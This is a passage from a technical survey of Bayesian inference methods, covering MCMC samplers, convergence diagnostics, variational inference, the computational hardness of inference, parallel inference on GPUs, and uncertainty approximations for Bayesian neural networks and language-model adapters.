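Swapping θ and θ′ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so moves between them are equally frequent in both directions and the posterior stays the same.

The output is a long list of draws, from which the user discards an early warm-up period. Neighbouring draws resemble each other, so software reports an effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would be equally informative. The chain rejects nearly all proposed steps if they are too large and moves slowly if they are too small. Theory usually guarantees that the chain reaches the posterior eventually, but Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) write in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*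 that its behaviour over a finite run can be "almost arbitrarily bad".

A variant called Gibbs sampling updates one unknown at a time by drawing it from its exact posterior given all the others. It never rejects a move, but it is also slow when unknowns are strongly correlated.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and NUTS

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the slope of the log posterior to make long moves that the chain will probably accept. One can picture a ball rolling over a landscape in which probable values of θ lie in the valleys. The user supplies a starting value, a step size ε and a number of steps L. Each iteration has three parts:

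1. Draw a random momentum r, with one standard normal component for each unknown.
2. Roll the ball for L steps. Each step adds (ε/2) × g to r, then ε × r to θ, then (ε/2) × g to r again, where g is the gradient of the log posterior at the current θ.
3. Compute the energy, ½ r·r − log posterior, at both ends of the path. Accept the new θ with probability min(1, exp(old energy − new energy)).

A perfect simulation would keep the energy constant and accept every move. The third part corrects the error caused by moving in discrete steps.

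HMC is sensitive to its step size ε and number of steps L. A large ε makes the simulation inaccurate, so the chain rejects many moves, while a small one wastes computation. If L is too small, the chain wanders as in Metropolis–Hastings, and if it is too large, the trajectory turns back towards its starting point.

*The No-U-Turn Sampler* (Hoffman and Gelman, 2011) introduced NUTS, an algorithm that removes the need to choose L. NUTS simulates one step forwards or backwards in time, then two more, then four, choosing the direction at random each time. It stops when the path begins to turn back on itself, judged by the angle between the momentum at one end and the line joining the two ends. It then picks one of the visited points. Simply stopping a forward path at its first turn would give wrong answers, because a path starting from the new point might not stop at the old one, so moves between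 the two points would no longer balance.

NUTS also adjusts the step size ε during warm-up. In Hoffman and Gelman's tests, it was at least as efficient as well-tuned HMC, even without counting the computation needed to tune HMC. Stan and PyMC use versions of NUTS by default.

### R-hat and divergent transitions

A single chain can look stable while it misses most of the posterior, so users run several from different starting points and compare them. The standard comparison is R-hat. Software cuts each chain in half, so that a drifting chain disagrees with itself, and computes

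R-hat = √( [ (N − 1)/N × W + B/N ] / W )

where N is the number of draws in each half, W is the average variance within the halves and B/N is the variance of their means. If all the chains cover the same distribution, R-hat is close to 1. Suppose that four chains of 1,000 draws each have variance 1, but two centre on 0 and two on 3. R-hat is then 1.9.

Vehtari and colleagues found that the traditional R-hat misses some serious failures. In one simulation, one of the four chains had only a third of the variance of the others, yet R-hat stayed below 1.1, the usual threshold at the time, in all 1,000 repetitions. It missed the difference because it compares the chains' means, which agreed. R-hat also missed a shifted chain when the distribution had infinite variance.

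R-hat compares Markov chains to check whether they have converged. "Rank-Normalization, Folding, and Localization: An Improved R-hat for Assessing Convergence of MCMC" replaces the draws with values based on their ranks, so that extreme draws can't dominate. It also computes R-hat a second time on the draws' distances from the median, so that a difference in spread between chains becomes a difference in means. The paper recommends at least four chains, an R-hat below 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400. No version of R-hat can detect a region that every chain has missed.

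Divergent transitions are another warning sign in HMC. Where the posterior is far too narrow for the step size ε, the simulated energy rises sharply when it should stay constant. The software then abandons the path and reports a divergence.

Hierarchical models often cause this. Suppose a drug company estimates the effects of many drugs and τ, the standard deviation of those effects. When τ is 1, the effects can vary widely, but when τ is 0.01, they must be nearly equal. The posterior is therefore shaped like a funnel. On a bell curve with standard deviation s, the simulation becomes unstable once the step size ε exceeds 2s. With ε = 0.5, the chain moves well at τ = 1 but fails when τ is below about 0.25. It rarely enters the neck of the funnel, where τ is small, so its draws overstate how much the drugs' effects differ.

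Even a few divergences therefore need to be addressed. A smaller ε helps but requires more steps. One can also rewrite each drug's effect as the average effect plus τ × z, where z has a standard normal prior. If there is little data on each drug, z varies on about the same scale whatever τ is, so the funnel largely disappears.

### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The user chooses a family of simple distributions q(θ), such as bell curves with adjustable means and widths, and the software looks for the member closest to the posterior. It relies on the identity

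log p(D) = E_q[ log p(D, θ) − log q(θ) ] + KL( q ‖ posterior )

where p(D, θ) is the prior times the likelihood and E_q is an average over draws from q. The divergence is never negative, so the first term on the right is a lower bound on log p(D), called the variational bound. Since log p(D) does not depend on q, raising the bound by some amount lowers the divergence by the same amount. Computing the bound does not require p(D).

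The software draws a few values from q, estimates how the bound would change with each mean and width, adjusts those means and widths, and repeats until the bound stops rising. It outputs the fitted q and the value of the bound. This is often much faster than MCMC, and each adjustment can use a small random batch of the data. But the result can be no better than the best member of the chosen family. Unlike a longer MCMC run, further optimisation after the bound has stopped rising does not bring the result closer to the posterior.

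The usual family is factorised, so it treats all the unknowns as independent. Suppose two unknowns each have posterior variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, as the slope and intercept of a line might. The best factorised bell curve gives each a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so its 95% interval for each unknown contains only 61% of that unknown's posterior probability.

The fit is too narrow because KL(q ‖ posterior) averages log(q/posterior) over draws from q. This heavily penalizes putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but hardly penalizes leaving out regions where the posterior has probability. In this example the posterior is a thin diagonal ridge. An independent q wide enough to cover the ridge would put much of its probability outside it, so the best fit shrinks to a small patch at the centre. For the same reason, q often covers only one peak when the posterior has several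 separate ones.

Widening every interval afterwards would not fix this. The variance of the two unknowns' sum comes out as 0.38 instead of 3.8, but the variance of their difference also comes out as 0.38 instead of 0.2. A forecast that depends on the difference is therefore already underconfident, and widening its interval would make it more so.

### Why no algorithm is fast on every model

In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. The reason is that a logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables can be turned into a network. Each variable is independently true with probability 1/2, and a final node is true if the variables satisfy all of the puzzle's conditions and false otherwise. The probability that this node is true equals the number of solutions divided by 2^n, so it is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Nobody knows a method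 that solves all such puzzles quickly, and most computer scientists believe there is none. Trying every combination is impractical, since 100 variables have about 10^30.

The problem remains for approximations with guaranteed accuracy. An estimate guaranteed to be within 10% of the true probability would be zero when the puzzle has no solution and positive when it has one, so computing it would solve the puzzle. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even a much weaker guarantee, an error below 0.5, is NP-hard to achieve for probabilities conditioned on data. Answering 0.5 every time already guarantees an error of at most 0.5.

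These theorems concern the worst case. Exact inference in a tree-shaped network takes time roughly proportional to the network's size. But probabilistic programs can express every Bayesian network and much more, so no general algorithm for them can be both fast and reliably accurate. Goodman and colleagues describe a procedure that performs any computable inference in the language Church, but they concede that it is "not generally practical".

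### More unknowns

Metropolis–Hastings needs smaller steps as the number of unknowns d grows. Suppose the unknowns have independent standard normal posteriors, and each proposal adds noise with variance δ to every unknown. The noise lowers the log posterior by an average of δ/2 per unknown, or dδ/2 in total. With 100 unknowns and δ = 1, the average drop is 50, and the chain almost never moves. To keep a reasonable acceptance rate, δ must shrink as 1/d. A random walk needs about 1/δ steps to cross a posterior of width 1, so the number of steps grows in proportion to d.

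Using gradients slows this growth. The Langevin algorithm is HMC with a single step per proposal, and Dobson, Sanz-Serna and Zygalakis (2026), in *Optimal scaling of MCMC algorithms*, use one formula to derive how much computation it and the random walk require. If a step of length h changes the energy by an amount of order h^ν for each unknown, the positive and negative changes largely cancel, leaving an average of order h^(2ν). The total over d unknowns stays constant if h² shrinks as d^(−1/ν). This rate is d^(−1) for the random walk, where ν is 1, and d^(−1/3) for the Langevin algorithm, where ν is 3. Beskos, Pillai and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal tuning of the Hybrid Monte-Carlo Algorithm*, proved that the computation grows even more slowly for full HMC, and found the acceptance rate at which it is most efficient.

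| Method | Steps per independent draw grow as | Increase for 10,000 times as many unknowns | Most efficient acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk Metropolis | d | 10,000 times | 23.4% |
| Langevin | d^(1/3) | 22 times | 57.4% |
| HMC | d^(1/4) | 10 times | 65.1% |

Each step also takes more computation as the number of unknowns, d, grows. Hoffman and Gelman give the total as growing as d² for a random walk and d^(5/4) for HMC if the computation per step is proportional to d. Dobson and colleagues construct Langevin-like proposals for which the number of steps grows as a power of d arbitrarily close to zero, although more accurate simulation generally takes more computation per step.

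These laws describe an ideal case in which the unknowns are independent and have the same distribution. In real posteriors, differences in width can matter more than the number of unknowns. If the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.01 in one direction and 10 in another, HMC must keep ε below 0.02 and needs at least 500 steps to travel 10 units, even with only two unknowns. Software estimates the widths during warm-up and uses them to rescale the unknowns. This works when each width is the same throughout the posterior, but in a funnel the widths change from one region to another.

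### More data

Every step of Metropolis–Hastings or HMC uses the whole data set, because the likelihood has a factor for each observation. With a million observations, 1,000 draws of 30 HMC steps each require 30 billion gradient calculations, one for each observation at each step. Neural network training avoids this by using a small random batch of data at each step, and one might hope to do the same here.

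Batches work badly with the acceptance rule. For a proposal one posterior standard deviation away, the log of the acceptance ratio typically changes by about 1. Estimating that change from m of the n observations gives a standard error of about √(n/m). For a batch of 1,000 out of a million, the standard error is about 32, far larger than the change that should determine whether to move.

A common alternative leaves out the acceptance rule and takes small Langevin steps with estimated gradients. This makes the posterior too wide. For a single unknown with a bell-shaped posterior, the variance comes out too large by a factor of about

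1 + δn/(4m)

where δ is the variance of the noise added at each step, measured in units of the posterior variance. With the same batch of 1,000, setting δ = 0.1 gives a variance about 26 times too large. Setting δ = 0.001 reduces the excess to 25%, but the chain then needs about 2,000 steps to forget where it was, and in that time it reads two million observations, or twice the full data set. For this simple method, small batches save little computation if the user wants an accurate width.

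Sommer and Rügamer nevertheless defend leaving out the acceptance rule for neural networks. They argue that with very many unknowns, the rule rejects almost every proposed draw, and that the error from having too few draws is usually worse than the error from discrete steps.

### Separate modes and discrete unknowns

A posterior can have several peaks, or modes, with almost no probability between them. If it consists of two equal bell curves centred ten standard deviations apart, the density halfway between them is about 1/134,000 of its value at the peaks. A chain that takes small steps can spend a very long time around one peak before it crosses to the other. HMC has the same problem, because the ball seldom has enough momentum to climb out of a valley that deep. If the centres are 20 standard deviations apart, the density halfway is lower by a further factor of about 10^16, and no practical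 run would cross.

R-hat reveals the problem if the chains start near different peaks, but doesn't fix it. The share of chains that end at each peak depends on where they started, so it can't be used to estimate how much probability the peak has. Vehtari and colleagues note that when peaks are well separated, the effective sample size is close to the number of peaks found, even after thousands of draws.

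Discrete unknowns cause a different difficulty because they have no gradient for HMC to follow. HMC can adjust an aircraft's position, but it can't move smoothly from two aircraft to three. The usual remedy is to sum over the discrete choices. Suppose a line is fitted to 100 data points, any of which may be an outlier. There are 2^100 combinations, but once the line is fixed, each point's status is independent of the others, so the sum needs only two terms per point, or 200 in all. This shortcut would fail if the statuses depended on each other in a complicated way.

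Stan's language does not allow discrete unknowns, so users must do this summation by hand. *Gen* (Cusumano-Towner, Saad and colleagues, 2018) compared systems on five problems, and Stan could handle only the regression with outliers, and only after someone had removed the discrete variables.

### The work of writing and debugging a model

Rewriting a funnel or summing out a discrete variable takes an expert's time. The expert first has to work out whether a high R-hat comes from the algorithm or the model. According to Vehtari and colleagues, users on Stan's forum regularly encounter chains that disagree because the model is misspecified or the data can't determine its parameters. Running these chains longer does not help.

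Slow inference also makes debugging slow, because every change to the model requires another run. If one fit takes ten minutes, a simulation-based calibration test with 1,000 fits takes a week on one machine.

### Programmable inference

In Gen, a user can write a custom proposal as a small program, and the system calculates the weights or acceptance probabilities that correct for it. As long as the proposal can reach every plausible value, a poor one slows inference but does not change the distribution that inference approaches. A good proposal starts closer to the posterior, which makes the KL term in the exp(KL) rule smaller.

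In tests by Gen's developers, proposals tailored to the problem made inference faster. To infer a person's pose from a depth image, they trained a neural network on simulated images and used its guesses as proposals. Gen then took 5 seconds per sample. Turing, a system that could only propose poses from the prior, took 90 seconds per sample and gave less accurate results. In a tracking problem, a proposal derived from the model's equations gave accurate answers in a tenth of the time that the default proposal needed.

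Other gains came from better engineering. On the regression with outliers, Gen ran each step 200 to 700 times as fast as the older Venture. Gen also saves programming work. For a time-series model, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues needed about 100 lines of Gen code, compared with 440 for a version written directly in the language Julia, though the Julia version ran about a quarter faster.

### Parallel hardware

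Graphics processors (GPUs) perform thousands of similar calculations at once, which suits algorithms with many independent draws. *Probabilistic Programming with Vectorized Programmable Inference* (Becker, Huot and colleagues, 2026) presents GenJAX, a version of Gen for GPUs. On a simple coin-tossing model, GenJAX took 0.106 milliseconds, compared with 0.105 for handwritten code. Adding draws to importance sampling takes almost no extra time until the processor is full.

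Adding processors helps only a little when the proposal is poor. A million draws cover a divergence of 13.8 nats, and a thousand processors that each make a million draws cover only 6.9 nats more. A better proposal can reduce computation far more. Becker and colleagues used sequential Monte Carlo to track a simulated robot. With a proposal that first tested a grid of positions against the sensor readings, five particles gave a more accurate result than 200 particles proposed from the prior. The five-particle run took 2.4 milliseconds, while the alternatives took more than 50.

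They also worked on a large discrete problem based on the Game of Life, in which simple rules turn one pattern of black and white cells into the next. The task was to find an earlier pattern that leads to a given one. A board of 1,024 by 1,024 cells has 2^1,048,576 candidates, but each cell interacts only with nearby ones, so Gibbs sampling can update large groups of cells at once. After 500 rounds, which took 2.8 seconds on a consumer GPU, the inferred pattern led to one that matched the target in 93% of cells. On a board of 512 by 512 cells, the GPU was 17 times as fast as an ordinary processor. The method quickly found a good approximate solution, but the result does not show that its draws represent the whole posterior.

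*Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Variational Inference* (Becker, Lew and colleagues, 2024) lets users customise variational inference in the same way, and the resulting code runs almost as fast as hand-written code. *Optimising Density Computations in Probabilistic Programs via Automatic Loop Vectorisation* (Lim, Lim and colleagues, 2025) automatically converts loops in Pyro programs into parallel operations. The converted programs ran 1.1 to 6 times as fast as with an existing method.

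MCMC is harder to speed up in this way because each step depends on the one before. Running many chains at once produces more draws, but each chain still needs its own warm-up. NUTS is especially inefficient on GPUs because its paths differ in length, so chains that finish early have to wait for the others.

Zoltowski, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Parallelizing MCMC Across the Sequence Length*, computed the steps of a single chain in parallel. They draw all the random numbers in advance, so each state is a fixed function of the previous one. The algorithm starts with a guess for the whole chain, approximates each function by a linear one around the guess, and solves the resulting linear equations in parallel to get a better guess. It repeats this until the chain stops changing. The final chain matches the one that step-by-step computation would produce, up to a small numerical tolerance.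 For one curved two-dimensional distribution, 147 repetitions produced 100,000 HMC draws.

| Problem | Method | Speed compared with step-by-step computation |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores in eight schools, 18 unknowns | Gibbs | about 2 times |
| Credit risk, few chains | Langevin | up to 20–30 times |
| Credit risk, 32 chains | Langevin | slightly slower |
| Sentiment of film reviews, 768 dimensions | Langevin | over 3 times |

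The gain comes from using parts of the processor that would otherwise be idle, so it disappears when 32 chains already fill the machine. Memory is another limit, because the basic version stores a d × d matrix for every step. For the larger problems, Zoltowski and colleagues therefore used approximations that keep only the matrix's diagonal. Because the method reproduces the step-by-step chain, it misses any mode that chain would have missed.

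## Bayesian neural networks and their approximations

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one value for each. Modern networks have too many weights for the exact posterior to be computed. Even a Gaussian approximation with a full covariance matrix is impractical. For a language model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, the matrix would have 4.9 × 10^19 entries and need about 100 exabytes at two bytes per entry. Storing samples of the weights takes less space, but thirty samples still need 420 gigabytes, and each prediction requires running the model thirty times.

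The posterior also has a complicated shape. Swapping two hidden units together with their connections doesn't change what a network computes. A layer of 16 units therefore has 21 trillion equivalent arrangements, and a peak of the posterior generally has that many copies. These copies are harmless because they all give the same predictions. Other peaks matter more because they correspond to networks whose predictions match on the training data but differ on other inputs. Practical methods keep only a small part of this posterior, and which part depends on the method.

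### Bell curves around one trained network

The Laplace approximation starts from a network trained in the ordinary way with a penalty on large weights. This training amounts to maximising the prior times the likelihood, so the trained weights θ* lie near a peak of the posterior. The method approximates the posterior by a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹, where the matrix H describes how sharply the log posterior curves downwards at θ*.

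In the treatment trial, the bell curve approximates the posterior poorly after three recoveries in four patients. It is centered on the posterior's peak at 0.75, and the curvature there gives it a standard deviation of 0.22, whereas the exact posterior has mean 0.67 and standard deviation 0.18. The bell curve also puts 12% of its probability on recovery rates above 1, which are impossible. The approximation is much better after 300 recoveries in 400 patients, when both standard deviations are 0.022. Large networks often have more weights than training examples, so many of their weights are closer to the four-patient case.

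For a network, H is as large as the full covariance matrix, so practical versions simplify it. Some keep only the diagonal, which drops all correlations between weights. Others treat each layer separately and approximate its block of H by a product of two smaller matrices. For a layer with 8 × 3,584 weights, this reduces 822 million entries to 13 million. All these versions cover only the peak that training found. Their main attraction is that a developer can add them to an already trained network.

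Factorised variational inference learns a mean and a width for every weight during training. This doubles the number of stored values, and ignoring correlations between weights makes the distribution too narrow, as the previous section showed. In *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, Kim (2026) fitted such a distribution to an image network with 305 million weights, starting from published pretrained weights. An ordinary training step took 0.20 seconds and used 2.1 gigabytes of memory, compared with 0.30 seconds and 6.9 gigabytes for standard variational inference. Kim's method matches the slope of the log of the fitted distribution to that of the log posterior at sampled weights. A step of this method took 0.43 seconds and used 2.3 gigabytes.

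On all four photograph collections Kim tested, this method had a lower ECE than standard variational inference, a Laplace approximation, dropout and small-batch sampling. On pictures of flowers, its ECE was 0.008, against 0.158 for standard variational inference. But Kim gives no ECE for the ordinary network, so the results don't show whether any of these Bayesian approximations improves calibration.

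An optimiser called IVON obtains the widths with almost no extra computation. Adam, the usual optimiser for large networks, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and uses it to set the step size. IVON instead keeps a running estimate of the loss's curvature with respect to each weight, and uses it to set both the step size and the width of that weight's distribution. At every step it draws weights from the current distribution and computes the gradient at those weights. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) used IVON to train versions of the language model GPT-2 from scratch with about as much computation as Adam needs. The distribution is still factorised, so it also omits correlations between weights.

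### Restricting the directions of uncertainty

An approximation can keep some correlations between weights by building the weights from a few shared factors. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) write each weight matrix as W = ABᵀ, where A and B have only r columns, and give every entry of A and B its own bell curve. With r = 10, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix needs 40,000 stored numbers, compared with 2 million for the factorised method. Weights in the same row of W vary together because they depend on the same entries of A. However, every sampled matrix has rank r or less. Such matrices have zero volume in the space of all matrices, which is what "singular" means in the title.

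Toure and Stephens trained small language networks to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Log loss in the table uses natural logarithms, and lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy | Log loss | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 81.2% | 0.490 | 9.9 million |
| Factorised variational inference | 75.2% | 0.552 | 19.8 million |
| Low-rank distribution | 80.6% | 0.527 | 1.5 million |
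| Deep ensemble of five | 82.5% | 0.434 | 49.6 million |

The low-rank network trained in 8 minutes, the factorised one in 23 and the ensemble in 65. The low-rank network had 33 times fewer parameters than the ensemble, but in a separate test of the same models it still used about half as much peak memory.

The low-rank network's probabilities were worse than the ordinary network's on this task, and also when Toure and Stephens predicted deaths in intensive care. In the intensive care test, the log loss was 0.433 for the low-rank network, 0.300 for the ensemble and 0.284 for the ordinary network. But the low-rank network was better at recognising unfamiliar patients. Trained on adults and shown newborns, it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.80, against 0.74 for the ensemble.

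The training data can also determine which directions stay uncertain. Close to θ*, a network behaves almost linearly:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ*) + J(x)(θ − θ*)

where J(x) lists how much the prediction at x changes with each weight. If a network has 200 million weights and its training set contains 1 million outputs, there are at least 199 million independent directions in which the weights can move without changing any training prediction, as far as this approximation holds. The kernel posterior spreads a bell curve over these directions and allows no variation in the others. Its samples are different ways to extend the same fit beyond the training data.

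If x₂ was zero in every training example for the model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, like the always-black pixel in the section on changed data, the kernel posterior fixes w₁ and leaves w₂ with its prior. A large x₂ then makes the prediction uncertain. But the variance is zero at the input (10, 0), which may also be far from the data, because the method treats the training outputs as noise-free and so drops any doubt about w₁. The 199 million directions are too many to store as a list, so algorithms remove the constrained directions one batch of data at a time, or keep a compressed record of the most important ones.

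### Small-batch sampling and deep ensembles

Stochastic-gradient sampling adds noise to each training step. It assumes no particular shape for the posterior, so it can follow a curved ridge that a Gaussian could not fit. Its weaknesses are that small batches introduce errors and that a single run usually explores the area around only one solution.

A deep ensemble, by contrast, keeps several solutions and ignores the range of plausible weights around each one. It also counts all its members equally, even if one solution lies in a much larger region of good weights and should count for more.

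Researchers disagree about whether an ensemble counts as Bayesian. The simplest regression from the section on changed data shows why it generally does not follow Bayes' rule. In that model, y = wx with ten observations at x = 1, the exact posterior variance of w is 1/11. Ordinary training has a single best answer here, so every member of an ensemble finds the same w and the ensemble reports no uncertainty at all. The variance becomes correct if each member adds its own random noise to the ten outcomes and is pulled towards its own random draw w₀ from the prior instead of towards zero. Each member's answer is then

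w = (w₀ + the sum of its ten noisy outcomes) / 11

Given the data, this has variance (1 + 10)/121 = 1/11.

Members of an ordinary deep ensemble disagree because training a neural network can end at many different solutions. This disagreement is often informative, and averaging over separate peaks of the posterior covers a part of it that a single bell curve misses. Sommer and Rügamer consider ensembles a strong method but a valid posterior approximation only in special cases. Whether ensembles qualify makes little practical difference, because the calibration theorem requires exact inference and so does not cover the other approximations either. All of these methods, including ensembles, need testing on held-out data.

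### The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study of 2021

To judge the approximations, researchers needed a reference close to the true posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues computed such a reference for small networks in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), using 512 of Google's TPU processors. Their main image network had only about 270,000 weights, but each Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draw on CIFAR-10 took about 70,000 steps, each using all the training data. The three chains went through the data about 60 million times in total, whereas ordinary training takes a few hundred passes.

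On test data resembling the training data, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave better forecasts than ordinary training or deep ensembles, though the same kind of sampling produced the failures on corrupted images described earlier. Changing the width or shape of the prior made little difference, and one long chain represented the posterior about as well as several shorter ones. Deep ensembles have the weakest claim to be Bayesian, but their forecasts were about as close to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as a standard stochastic-gradient sampler's were, and closer than those of factorised variational inference, which is derived from Bayes' rule.

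The study is still a benchmark for small networks, but three chains are too few to establish that the sampler found every important region. Sommer and Rügamer note that limited computing power restricted the study to a few sequential chains, and that later work on the same kinds of network puts more emphasis on running many chains in parallel.

### The cold posterior effect

In 2020 Wenzel, Roth and colleagues reported a result that seemed to count against Bayesian neural networks altogether. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, they sampled from

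p_T(θ | D) ∝ [ p(D | θ) p(θ) ]^(1/T)

where T is called the temperature. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and T = 1/4 counts each observation four times. The ordinary posterior predicted worse than conventional training, and "cold" posteriors with T well below 1 predicted better. This is the reverse of Grünwald and van Ommen's repair for misspecified regression, which gave the data less weight.

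Researchers first suspected the prior, which in most networks is an independent Gaussian on each weight, chosen for convenience. According to Sommer and Rügamer, later work traced much of the effect to data augmentation and the likelihood used in classification.

Data augmentation trains the network on cropped or mirrored copies of each image. If the copies of one photograph are as informative as four separate photographs, but the likelihood counts them as one, the posterior is too wide. Setting T = 1/4 then restores the right weight for the data. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues trained without augmentation and saw little sign of the effect.

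The likelihood can also understate how reliable the labels are. Laurence Aitchison pointed out that the makers of image datasets tend to leave out pictures that people can't label clearly. If three annotators independently call a picture a cat, and the network gives "cat" probability p, the likelihood of their agreement is p³. The standard likelihood is only p, and setting T = 1/3 raises it to p³.

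If these explanations are right, the effect comes from misspecification and is not evidence against Bayes' rule. In practice, though, almost all image networks use augmentation, and nobody knows how many independent photographs a set of cropped copies is equivalent to, so developers have to tune T on held-out data. The prior and the likelihood were supposed to determine the width of the posterior, but it then also depends on a setting chosen by trial and error.

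### Bayesian adapters for language models

Developers often adapt a language model to a new task with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps each pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a small correction BA. If W₀ is 3,584 × 3,584, B is 3,584 × 8 and A is 8 × 3,584, then B and A together have 57,344 weights, compared with 12.8 million in W₀. A Bayesian adapter puts a distribution over the correction alone, so it represents uncertainty about how to adapt the model but treats the pretrained weights as certain.

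The smallest of these distributions comes from Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*. Their method, ScalaBL, writes the correction as B diag(s) A, where s is a list of eight scaling factors. It learns a mean and a width for each factor, but only a single value for each entry of A and B. In a model with 7 billion weights, this adds 912 parameters to ordinary LoRA, while BLoB, an earlier method that learns a width for every entry of A, adds 1.6 million. Both methods average the forecasts from ten random draws.

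Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the average ECE over the six sets, in per cent.

| Method | 7 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| Ensemble of three | 9.0 | 4.1 |
| BLoB | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| ScalaBL | 4.0 | 4.4 |

Ordinary training was twice as well calibrated with the larger model as with the smaller one, while the Bayesian adapters did not improve, so ScalaBL's advantage over ordinary LoRA fell from 6.1 points to 0.7. The ensemble had the lowest ECE on four of the six sets, but BLoB had a slightly better average because of one set on which all the other methods did badly. A Laplace approximation over the adapter weights ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte processor.

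Ten runs of the smaller model take about twice as much computation as one run of the larger, so a developer might use the larger model instead. The larger model with ordinary LoRA was more accurate than the smaller one with ScalaBL on all six sets, and its log loss was lower on four. Its log loss was higher on the two sets with the fewest training examples (640 and about 1,100), at 1.08 and 0.49 against 0.51 and 0.31 for the smaller model. This is the expected pattern, since Bayesian averaging matters most when data are scarce.

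None of the methods stayed calibrated on harder questions. After fine-tuning on school science, the smaller model's ECE on undergraduate chemistry was 23% with ordinary LoRA and 17% with ScalaBL.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan et al., 2026) puts distributions over both LoRA matrices, A and B. Each is a random 9 × 9 matrix expanded to full size by learned projections, with some noise added. A small invertible network reshapes the distribution of the 9 × 9 matrix so that it need not be a bell curve. Training took 1.23 times as long as with ordinary LoRA, and a prediction averaged over four samples took 2.8 times as long.

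With Llama 2, an older model with 7 billion weights, Bayesian-LoRA reduced the ECE on the set with 640 training examples from 30.8% to 4.9%, the most striking of six results. It was the most accurate method on five of the six sets but had the lowest ECE on only two. On one set of science questions, its ECE was 9.2%, compared with 4.6% for simple temperature scaling. On mathematics problems, it lowered the ECE of a 14-billion-weight model from 12.2% to 5.8%. For a model with 30 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active at a time, the ECE fell from 9.0% to 6.3%.

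Both groups measured calibration mainly on questions with a few fixed answers or a checkable solution, so their results provide little evidence about whether a model can detect when a paragraph it wrote is wrong.

### Scaling laws for uncertainty

With enough data, a model's epistemic uncertainty might become too small to be worth computing. In the regression with n observations at x = 1, the variance of w is 1/(n + 1), so ten times as much data cuts it to about a tenth. Well-behaved statistical models generally follow this pattern, but neural networks may not, because the data leave many of their weights undetermined.

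In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained networks on increasingly large subsets of several data sets and measured uncertainty with dropout, deep ensembles, variational inference and MCMC. Epistemic uncertainty roughly followed a power law, N^γ, where N is the number of training examples. The exponent γ varied with the network, the method and the training settings. With γ = −1, a hundred times as much data leaves 1% of the uncertainty, and with γ = −0.5 it leaves 10%. Rosso and colleagues conclude that even large data sets typically leave enough epistemic uncertainty to be worth measuring.

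The evidence for a precise law is weaker than the title suggests. Many of the image experiments used 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the data, and many kinds of curve look like power laws over a fourfold range. The strongest evidence comes from a toy problem with two crescent-shaped groups of points. A small network sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo learned from between 100 and 1 million points, and the trend over the first few thousand predicted the results for larger datasets well.

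Some trends also depended on how the researchers measured uncertainty. When they trained larger image networks on the same data, epistemic uncertainty rose under IVON but not under dropout. When they combined dropout with an optimiser that looks for flat regions of the loss, epistemic uncertainty rose as they added data. The measured exponents therefore reflect the approximation as well as the posterior, so a developer can't apply an exponent from one method to another.

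Rosso and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model, on two tasks and computed a Laplace approximation over its adapter weights. The estimated uncertainty was the same whatever share of the fine-tuning data they used. They suspect that pretraining on an enormous amount of data had already removed most of the uncertainty the method could express. The Laplace approximation may also have been too crude to detect a change. In either case, a developer could not use the reported uncertainty to judge whether more fine-tuning examples would help, which is one of the main reasons to measure epistemic uncertainty.

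### Sommer and Rügamer's case for sampling

Sommer and Rügamer argue that researchers avoid sampling because it used to be slow. It once took 10 or 100 times as long as training, they write, but a chain that starts from a well-trained network now takes only about as long as the training did. They propose using optimisation to find several good solutions in parallel, then sampling around each one. On a small regression problem, one such chain with 1,000 samples predicted as well as an ensemble of 35 networks and took less time.

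They collected these results for larger networks:

| Network and data | Weights | Measure | Without sampling | With sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Log loss | 0.30 (ensemble) | 0.26 |
| | | Accuracy | 90% | 91% |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Log loss | 0.99 (ensemble) | 0.77 |
| | | Accuracy | 77% | 77% |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Log loss | 0.56 (weight averaging) | 0.31 |
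| | | Calibration error | 0.014 | 0.005 |

Sampling improved the probabilities more than the accuracy. For the largest network, sampling was compared with weight averaging, which merges the weights from different stages of training into one network. This comparison is less demanding than the other two because it shows that many sampled networks beat a single network, but not whether they would beat an ensemble. The table also includes Duffield and colleagues' experiment with Llama 3, in which they sampled 218 million of the model's 8 billion weights.

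When sampling takes as long as optimisation, running ten chains from ten separately trained networks uses about as much compute as twenty training runs, twice as much as an ensemble of ten. This hardly matters for a network that trains in an hour, but for a language model whose training occupies a data centre for months, even a second training run would be a serious expense.

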